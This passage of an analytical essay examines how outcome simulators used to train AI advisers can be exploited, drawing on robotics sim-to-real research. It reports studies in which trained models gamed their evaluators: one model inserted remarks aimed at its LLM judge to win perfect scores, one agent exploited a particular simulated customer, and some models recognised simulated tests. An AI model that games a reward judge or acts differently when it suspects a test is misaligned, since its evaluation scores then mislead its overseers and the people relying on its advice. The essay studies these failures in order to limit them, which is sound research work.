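| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 76% |

The simulator's score for each adviser is right on average. Picking the highest score introduces bias, because that score is usually too high by chance.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimization bias. They define it for a robot trained in n random versions of a simulator:

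b = E[ max_θ Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max_θ E[ J(θ, ξ) ] ≥ 0, where Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ J(θ, ξᵢ)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, ξ for the simulator's settings, and J(θ, ξ) for the policy's expected reward under those settings. Ĵₙ(θ) is the policy's average reward over the n simulator versions used in training. The bias is the highest score any policy gets on those n versions, averaged over all possible draws of them, minus the true score of the best policy.

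The best score any policy gets on n versions of the simulator is, on average, at least as high as the truly best policy's true score. On any draw of n versions, the top-scoring policy does at least as well as the truly best policy, whose average score over all draws is its true score. Muratore and colleagues also show that the apparent best score falls or stays the same, on average, as n increases.

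Chance errors like these make the developer too optimistic, but they don't make the search harmful. If the advisers' real scores also vary and everything is normally distributed, the winner is still better than average. If simulated and real scores have a correlation of ρ, a fraction ρ² of the winner's simulated lead over the average is real, or about half when ρ is 0.71. The developer can also remove the lucky part of the winner's score by scoring the winner again on new simulated people.

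Errors that the simulator repeats are more dangerous. Suppose that simulated officials grant every appeal, and that one adviser in a thousand tells everyone to appeal. That adviser scores 0.95 in simulation but helps only 40% of real people. A test of ten randomly chosen advisers has a 1% chance of including one of these, so the developer will probably see a high correlation between simulated and real scores. But if the developer picks the best of 5,000, the winner will be one of these advisers more than 99% of the time. Testing the winner on new simulated people won't reveal the problem, because the simulated officials will grant their appeals too. Training can find the habit of always recommending an appeal sooner than random search would, since it moves towards higher scores.

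### Robots that exploited their simulators

The robots that Kadian and colleagues found sliding along walls benefited from a second simulator error. The simulator measured each slide as a straight line from start to finish, even where that line passed through a wall. A route could therefore count as shorter than the shortest possible one, and the training score rewarded short routes.

In simulated copies of scanned buildings, the three policies trained with sliding scored 0.61 on average with sliding switched on and 0.34 with it off. The six policies trained without sliding dropped less, from 0.63 to 0.46. In the real test room, though, the first group did slightly better, scoring 0.61 against 0.55. The two groups had also trained with different amounts of motor noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding. Still, it shows that a policy can exploit a simulator and work fairly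 well on a real robot.

Kadian and colleagues fixed the problem by turning off sliding. According to *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025), most researchers now do the same, but sliding is still on by default, and one published program appears to have left it on.

A simulator that learns from data can have faults that nobody can switch off. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a neural network that predicts the movements of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Singh rebuilt the network, trained walking policies inside several versions of it, and tested the policies in a conventional physics simulator that stood in for reality.

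Policies trained in three of the rebuilt versions earned between 3.79 and 5.13 in imagined reward, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained in the original. But they fell in every test episode, while the policy from the original fell in 10%. Later policies from the original fell more often. The rebuilt versions were trained on about 160 seconds of walking that included no falls, and at most 0.2% of their imagined episodes ended in one. Training had also taken the policies into situations 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those the original designers' own policy reached. An outcome simulator trained mostly on people whose plans worked could be just as bad at predicting failure.

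Singh then trained the original simulator further on data from the test physics. All 18 copies predicted the robot's movement more accurately than the original, one step and eight steps ahead. Yet policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk, and Singh doesn't know why. The study covers one robot, with no hardware tests and little policy training, but it clearly shows that a simulator can become more accurate on recordings and worse to train on.

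### Ways to limit exploitation

Muratore and colleagues built the bias into a rule for when to stop training:

1. Train a candidate policy in a set of random versions of the simulator.
2. Train several reference policies, starting from the candidate, each in its own new set of versions.
3. Compare the candidate with each reference policy in the versions where that reference trained.
4. Calculate an upper confidence limit for how much worse the candidate does. Stop if the limit is low enough, and otherwise start again with more versions.

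If a little retraining in new versions of the simulator greatly improves a candidate policy, the policy was fitted too closely to the old versions. The researchers tested the method on two real machines, one balancing a ball on a plate and the other a pole on a cart. Policies trained in a single version of the simulator succeeded in that version, but on the real machines they failed every trial with the pole and all but two with the ball. Policies trained in many versions mostly worked. Some of these were trained by another method without the stopping rule, so the test is better evidence for varying the simulator than for the rule. The rule also assumes that reality lies within the range of simulated versions.

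Another safeguard is to test on a simulator that wasn't used in training, as Suh and colleagues did with their second simulated user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) shows what such a test can catch. It trained two customer-service agents, one with predictable customers and the other with customers whose replies varied more. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customers in training, and GPT-4.1 played them in the test.

The agent trained with predictable customers earned more reward during training and kept doing well in tests with DeepSeek customers. With GPT-4.1 customers, its score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The other agent earned less reward in training but finished with a higher score with GPT-4.1 customers. The researchers suspect that the first agent had learned phrasings that drew hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek. The experiment shows that the agent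 exploited one simulator, but because no real customers took part, it doesn't show how much performance the agent would have lost with people. A developer who keeps using the GPT-4.1 simulator to decide when to stop training will also gradually select for that simulator's errors.

Engineers can also penalize a policy for going where the simulator is unreliable. One method trains several predictors and subtracts their disagreement from the reward. This can't detect an error that all the predictors share. The penalty can also be too large. In one of Singh's simulators, it outweighed any reward for walking, and the policy learned to end each simulated episode after a single step. An adviser trained with a similar penalty might learn to refuse to give advice.

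Koos, Mouret and Doncieux used real trials instead. As Muratore and colleagues describe it, the method learns to score each solution by how well the simulation matches reality, so a search can avoid solutions the simulator gets wrong. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) repairs the simulator itself. A second model, called a critic, searches for the situations where the simulator is most wrong, and the next round of simulator training concentrates on them.

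The best low-compute check in Singh's study was to run the designers' own working policy inside each simulator. The test measured how closely the policy followed its speed commands and how little the simulator's predictors disagreed. Each measure had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with how well newly trained policies walked in the test physics. Ranking the simulators by short-range prediction error put them partly in reverse order. Developers of an outcome simulator could feed it advice from experienced debt counsellors and check whether the counsellors' clients do about as well in simulation as they did in life. Singh warns that, because all the simulators descended from one original, the check may only have measured how far each had moved from it.

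### Does hindsight remove the incentive to mislead?

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in a world model do no such harm in RLHS. With instant ratings, the adviser gets a higher rating by raising the person's expectations, but in RLHS the world model supplies the outcome. If developers leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt, its errors don't depend on what the adviser said. They conclude that the adviser has no incentive to distort anything.

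Judging advice after a simulated outcome removes the reward for misleading the evaluator about that outcome. Once the world model shows that the television lacks 8K, nothing the adviser said can change that. But the adviser still influences which option the person chooses, and the world model may overrate some options more than others.

Suppose someone in debt can either take out a consolidation loan or negotiate with the lenders. In reality, the loan is worth 2 to the borrower and negotiating is worth 5. The world model scores negotiating correctly but always scores the loan 4 too high, at 6.

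| What the adviser gives | People who choose the loan | Average simulated value | Average real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate account of both options | 20% | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| An account that exaggerates the loan's benefits | 80% | 5.8 | 2.6 |

Training on the simulated outcomes would reward the exaggeration, although it costs people 1.8 on average. The world model's error about the loan is 4 whatever the adviser says, exactly as the argument requires. In general, for a message m and options o,

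simulated value of m = real value of m + Σₒ p(o | m) b(o)

where p(o | m) is the share of people who choose option o after the message, and b(o) is how much the world model overrates that option. The message can't change b(o), but it can change p(o | m), so the adviser gains by steering people towards overrated options. The incentive disappears only if the world model overrates every option equally.

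This objection is an argument, not an experimental result, and Liang and colleagues don't discuss it. But their dishwasher example fits the pattern, because the feedback overrated an expensive purchase that the adviser had steered the customer towards.

The best reply is that the adviser with the highest simulated value can be worse than the best possible adviser by at most the difference between the largest and smallest b(o), which is 4 in this example. If the real gap were larger, the best possible adviser would have had the higher simulated value. A better world model lowers this limit. With instant ratings, by contrast, the adviser can gain from any false promise that people believe, so a more persuasive adviser can do more damage.

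The RLHS experiments also support the reply, because using a much weaker world model did little harm. True utility stayed positive even when the adviser's own small model served as the world model. The average satisfaction score exceeded true utility by 0.37 with the small model and 0.23 with the large one, compared with 1.68 with instant ratings.

But this result doesn't answer the objection. The hidden table supplied the facts about each product, so the small model couldn't overrate one. Researchers could run a simple, direct test by altering the table used for feedback so that it falsely lists extra features for one brand, then checking whether the trained adviser starts to push that brand.

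### When the simulator reads the advice

The independence argument also weakens if the simulator's input has to include the advice. Whether a landlord accepts late rent may depend on the wording of a letter the adviser drafted, and the simulator can't account for that wording if it is told only that the tenant wrote to the landlord. But if it is given the adviser's whole reply, its input also includes the adviser's assurances. If the reply says that landlords nearly always agree, the simulator may be more likely to write that this one did. The adviser can then increase the simulator's error by sounding confident, just as it could raise a person's expectations before an instant rating.

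In RLHS, the conversation doesn't affect the facts about the product, but it can still influence the simulated customer, who reads it before choosing a product and again when comparing the two shops.

*OdysSim* (2026) trained a model to take part in simulated social situations and used another language model to judge the dialogue. The trained model learned to exploit the judge by inserting remarks aimed at it, such as a claim that the relationship deserved a perfect score. The detected rate of this behaviour was roughly 20% to 25% until the researchers added a detector and a penalty, which brought it close to zero. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that when simulated users agree with an assistant's mistakes, the assistant can similarly learn to seek their approval instead of completing the task.

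Developers could reduce the problem by splitting the simulator in two. One model would read the whole conversation and predict what the person does, because reassurance does affect whether people act. A second model would receive only those actions, including the text of any letter, and predict how the landlord or the bank responds. The adviser could still steer people towards actions that the second model overrates, but its assurances would no longer reach that model.

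### Checking again after training

Kadian and colleagues reached a high correlation by adjusting their simulator, but only for policies that had already finished training. A policy trained later in the improved simulator might learn to exploit a different fault, and the old correlation would not reveal it.

Roboticists therefore return to the real system between rounds of training. In *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020) train a policy in a randomized simulator, measure its reward on the real robot, and use that reward to choose the range of simulator settings for the next round.

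Automatic checks need renewing too. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes a simulated user trained to fool a discriminator, a model that classifies conversations as simulated or real. When the researchers trained the discriminator only once, the simulated user learned to exploit its flaws, and the simulated conversations became easier to distinguish from real ones. Retraining the discriminator as the simulated user trained prevented this.

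For an adviser, the equivalent is to follow up a new random sample of people after each round of training and compare the gap between simulated and real scores with the gap in earlier rounds. If simulated scores rise much faster than real ones, training is probably exploiting the simulator, even if real scores are still improving.

With small samples, the developer will detect only large failures. If each round has 100 people and a success rate near 50%, each rate has a standard error of 0.05, so two rounds must differ by about 0.14 for the developer to be fairly confident that the change is real. With 400 people, the figure is about 0.07. In either case, the developer would miss a decline of 0.03 from one round to the next, and so should also compare each round with the first.

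## What changes when there is no physical ground truth?

An engineer who doubts a simulated result can put the physical robot back in its starting position and see what happens. The real result is often harder to observe and interpret with advice, because nobody can restart a person's life, people disagree about what a good outcome is, and the advice itself may change the result. Each of these differences weakens at least one robotics practice, though a partial substitute usually exists.

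### One person takes only one path

Roboticists rank policies by running them one after another in the same scene. A developer can't do this with two advisers and one real person, because someone who resigns on the first adviser's advice can't also stay in the job on the second's. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. For a person u, the effect of getting advice A instead of advice B is

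Y_A(u) − Y_B(u)

Here Y_A(u) is that person's outcome after advice A and Y_B(u) is their outcome after advice B, and nobody can observe both.

Engineers get around the problem by assuming what Holland calls temporal stability, which means that the result doesn't depend on when the test takes place, and causal transience, which means that one test doesn't affect the next. These assumptions are reasonable for a light switch and usually good enough for a robot arm, but neither is reasonable for someone who has just spent six months on a repayment plan that failed.

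Randomized trials are a partial substitute. A developer can assign people to advisers at random and compare the average outcomes, but Holland points out that an average may be irrelevant to a particular person if the effect varies a lot. Suppose a trial finds that plan A works for 60% of people and plan B for 40%. At least two explanations fit:

| | Both plans work | Only A works | Only B works | Neither works |
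|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is at least as good for everyone | 40% | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Different people need different plans | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% |

If A is at least as good for everyone, the adviser should always recommend it, and 60% is the highest success rate possible with these plans. If different people need different plans, an adviser that could tell who needs which plan could help everyone. A larger trial couldn't distinguish these two cases, because both would produce the same two averages. An outcome simulator can write a person's future under each plan, but a developer can check only one of those futures against the person's real life.

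Breaking the results down by group helps a little. If B does better than A among people with irregular incomes, for example, B must be better for at least some of them. But even if A does better in every group, B may still be better for some people scattered across the groups.

### Plausible text is a weaker constraint than physics

Robot simulators rest on physical models that engineers derive from first principles, as Aljalbout and colleagues note. These models help where data are missing. For example, an engineer who has measured the mass of a robot arm in slow movements can use it to predict fast ones, because the same equations of motion apply. The prediction may still be wrong about friction or bending.

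*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a black box, trained on a particular collection of texts, that takes in text and puts out text. The model's account of an unfamiliar situation may be right, but no known law of behaviour guarantees it. A simulator that fits the outcomes of familiar advice may therefore be wrong about advice that nobody has tried, which makes system identification less reliable.

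One likely error is inventing differences that don't exist. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison by Cui and colleagues, who had language models take part in 156 published psychology and management experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, with the same direction and statistical significance. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people, depending on the model. Some of those effects may be real but too small for the human samples to detect. Still, if one model had both rates, it would find effects about as often where people showed none as where they showed one, so its significant results would be almost worthless as evidence. An outcome simulator with this fault would often favour one piece of advice when the choice made no difference.

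A program that keeps track of money, deadlines and legal rules would restore some constraints, and well-established findings about human behaviour might add others. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) reconstructs 12 published studies and tests whether simulated participants reproduce the effects that later human evidence supports. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which describes the testing platform, reports that current simulated participants fall short in specific, diagnosable ways. Passing such a test would be reassuring, but these findings constrain behaviour much less than the laws of motion constrain physical objects. Knowing about a bias in how people choose between gambles, for example, barely helps predict whether a particular tenant will open a letter from the court.

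### Advice can change the outcome it predicts

Predictions about people can affect what they do, whereas an engineer's prediction of a block's weight doesn't change the weight. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of Zillow, a property website whose house price predictions directly affect sale prices. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that such predictions can be self-defeating or self-fulfilling.

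*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the notation D(θ) for the data that arise when people use a model with parameters θ. A developer might fit an outcome simulator to records from people who used the old adviser, D(θ₀), and then use the simulator to train a new adviser with parameters θ₁. But the new adviser's users will produce different data, D(θ₁). Roboticists also have to repeat system identification, because robots wear out and floors get dirty. With advice, though, refitting the simulator and training another adviser on it can change the system again, because each new adviser changes what people do.

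*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) describes a Danish trial that shows what can happen when many people get the same tip. The trial included everyone receiving unemployment benefit in Denmark, about 92,000 people. On the official job-search website, some saw how many vacancies there were in their chosen occupations, some saw suggestions for related occupations, and some saw both. A control group saw only general information about the website. The researchers also gave advice to a larger share of people in some regions than in others, and they used official registers to follow everyone's work and earnings for a year.

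In regions where fewer than half of job seekers got advice, either kind of advice on its own raised recipients' working hours and earnings by 8.5% to 9.5%. Recipients did only about as well as the control group in regions where more than three quarters got advice. The registered job applications suggest this was because recipients in those regions were applying for the same kinds of jobs as one another.

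An outcome simulator that follows one person at a time would miss this, because each simulated applicant would face the same competition no matter how many others got the tip. A small randomized trial would miss it too, so the correction from paired trials would be right for the first thousand users but wrong for the next million. Varying the share of people who get the advice, as Altmann and colleagues did, works well when people compete mainly within their own region. A developer could also simulate many applicants together, with a limited number of jobs.

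Even an accurate simulator may do harm. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that it is always possible to predict social events accurately, however the predictions influence them, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. Suppose a simulator predicts that a 55-year-old man won't find work as an electrician if he retrains. The adviser tells him not to bother, so he never retrains or works as an electrician. Nothing in his record contradicts the prediction, even if he would have found work. To discover the error, the developer would need records from similar people who retrained anyway, perhaps because a trial had randomly encouraged some of them to.

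### A good outcome depends on whom one asks, and when

The performance gap is the difference between a policy's simulated and real scores, so measuring it requires agreement on how to score the result. Engineers can usually agree that a robot should stay upright, but for much advice, even a perfect prediction of each option's outcome doesn't settle which option is better.

Suppose a simulator correctly predicts that moving to another city for a job will give someone 8 out of 10 for money and 3 for time with family, while staying will give 5 and 7. If w is the weight the person puts on money and 1 − w the weight on family, the totals are

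Moving: 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w

Staying: 5w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 2w

Moving is better if w is above 4/7, or about 0.57. Data about the job market can't reveal w, so the adviser has to ask for it.

Customer service already has a simpler form of this problem. The automatic check in Zhou and colleagues' study gave only a pass or a fail, so an agent that did what the customer wanted got the same pass as one that correctly refused a request against company policy, even though the two customers may feel very differently about the result.

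The answer can also change with time. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long randomized study of AI systems that either sought or avoided a personal relationship with the user. Relationship-seeking AI made people feel more positive in the moment, by about 2.5 percentage points, but this benefit faded over repeated conversations, and long-term well-being didn't improve. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) found an early effect in the other direction. People who discussed a personal problem with an AI felt slightly worse straight afterwards than people who chatted about their hobbies, but the difference had disappeared two to three weeks later. Ratings taken straight after the conversation would have overstated both the benefit of the relationship-seeking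 AI and the drawback of the personal advice.

A developer can reduce the problem by asking people what they want before they get any advice, then scoring money, health and relationships separately on dates fixed in advance. Measuring how stable people's answers are also helps. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that used long interviews with about 1,000 people to build a simulated version of each one. The simulated versions predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. An outcome simulator's accuracy score should make a similar allowance for ratings that people would change on their own.

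But some changes in a person's values aren't random. Someone who moves for a job may come to care more about their career and be glad they moved, but if they had stayed, they might have been equally glad to be near family. It isn't obvious which set of values we should use to judge the advice.

### Mistakes that the adviser and the simulator share

A robot's policy may learn its simulator's mistakes, but a test on the real robot can expose them. An adviser and its outcome simulator may have learned about tenancy law from the same web pages, and there may be no quick real-world test. If both models have learned an appeal deadline that is later than the real one, the adviser may recommend appealing too late, and the simulated tribunal will hear the case anyway.

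Suppose the adviser answers 1,000 factual questions and gets 100 wrong, and the simulator would also get 100 wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they will both miss about 10 of the same questions, and the simulator can catch the adviser's other 90 mistakes. If they both miss 60 of the same questions, it can catch only 40. The simulator is 90% accurate in both cases, so the developer can't judge from its accuracy alone how useful it is for checking this adviser.

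A second simulator held back for testing may make the same mistakes as the first, since models from different companies may have learned from much the same text. Zhou and colleagues conclude that when simulators agree, a result is less likely to depend on one model or prompt, but that this agreement can't replace a check with people.

Developers can measure part of the problem by giving both models questions with known answers and counting the mistakes they share. Supplying the simulator with real laws and prices would also help.

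### Advisers that recognize a simulated user

Measuring the performance gap also assumes that the policy is the same in simulation and in reality. An adviser that can tell simulated people from real ones may treat them differently, and its simulated score would then describe behaviour that real people never see. A robot can also react to unrealistic lighting or textures, but a language model can detect much subtler signs, such as a message that is slightly too tidy.

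In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied simulated safety tests, in which one model plays the user and the surrounding software while another model is tested. They showed the tested model a transcript of a simulated test and one of real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell the difference would choose the simulated transcript half the time. They then made the simulation more realistic by writing several versions of each step and revising them with the tested model's feedback.

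| Tested model | Chose the ordinary simulation | Chose the improved simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Comparing two finished transcripts is easier than noticing a simulation halfway through a conversation, so these figures probably overstate how often models recognize one unprompted. But in the improved tests, both Claude models also became more likely to abandon their own assessment when a sympathetic user pushed back once, which would be a serious fault in an adviser. Recognition may not be the cause, because the improved tests were also longer, with requests introduced more gradually.

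Some unrealistic tests are easier to fix than others. A model may suspect it is being tested because of the task itself or because of the surroundings, such as the user's messages (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). Asking for help with a debt is an ordinary task, so the messages are likely to be the main giveaway in simulated advice. Training a simulator to imitate users can make its messages much more convincing. In *TRACER* (2026), human judges comparing real and simulated users picked out general-purpose language models over 98% of the time, but picked out a simulator trained this way only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. An AI adviser might still notice patterns that people miss. If it does, *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) warns that training the adviser may improve its behaviour only towards simulated users.

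One partial solution is to start from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI takes a past conversation up to one of the user's messages and has a new model write the next reply. The new models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. The researchers also used the replies to forecast the rates of different kinds of misbehaviour after release. For types of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for an older test built from difficult prompts. One forecast was far too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the real rate was 35.2, mainly because the test setup didn't fully match the real one.

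The method produces only one reply per conversation. A developer could use it to see what an adviser would tell real people, but would still have to simulate what those people say next and what happens to them.

### Some robots are hard to check, and some advice is easy

The difference in ground truth between robotics and advice is one of degree. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that some physical systems are chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start leads to a very different result. Even a perfect model of the air couldn't reproduce a particular drone's flight through turbulence. Floors vary unpredictably, parts wear out, and the people around a robot behave in complex and often irrational ways. A robot that helps the same patient at home for a year would have many of an adviser's problems.

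An engineer can fly the same drone through turbulence a hundred times, replacing a motor if it wears out, and compare the spread of results with the simulated spread. The developer of a simulator that judges career advice can't repeat one person's career this way. A hundred careers come from a hundred different people, so the spread in their outcomes also reflects differences between those people.

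Some advice, though, is easier to check than a robot's movement. If an adviser suggests two ways to fix a program, the developer can run both on the same input and see both results. The table sorts advice by how soon and how clearly its outcome shows.

| Advice about | When the outcome shows | How clear it is |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a program | Seconds or minutes | Tests pass or fail, and the developer can try every option |
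| Buying a television | Days | It has the required feature or it doesn't |
| Claiming a benefit | Weeks or months | The office accepts or refuses, but might have done the same without the advice |
| Finding a job or clearing a debt | Months or years | Income and debts are countable, but luck and other people's choices matter |
| Settling a quarrel with a friend | Days to years | The two friends may disagree about how it went |
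| Leaving a job or a partner | Years | There is no agreed measure, and nobody sees the other path |

The robotics practices work best for advice near the top of the table. Further down, real outcomes take longer to collect and are weaker evidence of whether the advice was good. An outcome simulator's overall accuracy can therefore mislead, because most of the cases used to measure it will probably come from near the top, where outcomes are easier to check.

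### A good match is only partial confirmation

Earth scientists have worked with a similar problem for decades. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argue that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true because such systems are open, meaning they depend on influences and quantities that the modeller doesn't fully know. In their example, someone promises to stay at home and work if it rains, but when it rains, the person is out because their mother has died. The statement was incomplete rather than false. Advice can likewise fail for a reason missing from the simulator's description of the person.

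A faulty model can still match the data, because different models can produce the same output and two errors can cancel out. For example, an outcome simulator could produce the right eviction rate even if its simulated people follow plans too readily and its simulated landlords refuse too often.

Even data held back for testing may not stay separate from the fitting. Oreskes and colleagues observe that groundwater models usually do badly on the held-back data, so modellers adjust them again and the test becomes part of the fitting. The same would happen if a developer followed up 100 people to test a simulator and rewrote its prompt after each disappointing result.

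These arguments apply to robot simulators too, as the hidden damper in the kitchen drawer showed. But Oreskes and colleagues accept that a model becomes more credible as it matches more observations, and more varied ones. For advice, those observations come slowly. They recommend describing how well a model fits particular data instead of calling it validated. For example, a developer could report that a simulator picked the better of two debt plans in 14 out of 20 towns.

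Hullman and colleagues similarly argue that if simulated and real participants give matching results in one study, researchers can reasonably use the simulation to explore ideas or choose the next study. But the match can't rule out systematic errors in that next study. For firm conclusions, they recommend correcting the simulated answers with human data, as prediction-powered inference does.

### What happened to people who took an AI's advice

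Some trials now provide real data on what happens to people after they get advice from AI. Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their own health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, which used one of eight sets of instructions. A control group chatted with it about hobbies. About 95% of participants completed the follow-up two to three weeks later.

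Among those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the AI's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, because the chatbot also made suggestions about hobbies. Over 60% of people followed the advice even when the stakes were high. For the actuation gap, this means that a simulator in which hardly anyone acts on advice would also be wrong.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. At follow-up, the average difference between the personal-advice group and the hobby-chat control group was −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04), so they found no lasting benefit or harm. A similar share of each group, between 6% and 8%, got noticeably worse on measures of depression or anxiety.

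The trial can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped or neither did, because everyone talked to a chatbot. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies, and people chose whether to follow it. They also reported their own behaviour, which they may have misremembered or exaggerated. A general well-being score may not reflect a small but useful success, such as getting a deposit back from a landlord.

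Other trials have looked for effects that a simulator of one person's problem might leave out. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal advice over three weeks. The sycophantic AI affected how people felt about dealing with other people. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a related experiment in which sycophantic advice weakened people's intentions to act for the good of others. An outcome simulator that reported only whether the original problem was solved would miss both effects.

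*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which 625 people were asked to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. It reports less loneliness and more social contact after the longer break. The study concerns AI use in general, so it can't show whether any particular advice was good or bad.

These studies lasted only weeks and relied largely on self-reports. The Danish job-search trial had a year of official records, but its tips came from vacancy data and past job changes, not from a conversation with a language model. A trial that combined AI conversations with such records would be much more useful for testing an outcome simulator.

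Existing trials can still provide a demanding test of an outcome simulator. A developer could give it descriptions of the 2,302 British participants, simulate both kinds of conversation, and check whether it predicts the trial's result, which was no lasting difference in well-being. A simulator that tends to invent effects would probably fail. A newer model may have been trained on the published results, so a fairer test would use a new trial and record the simulator's predictions before the results come out.
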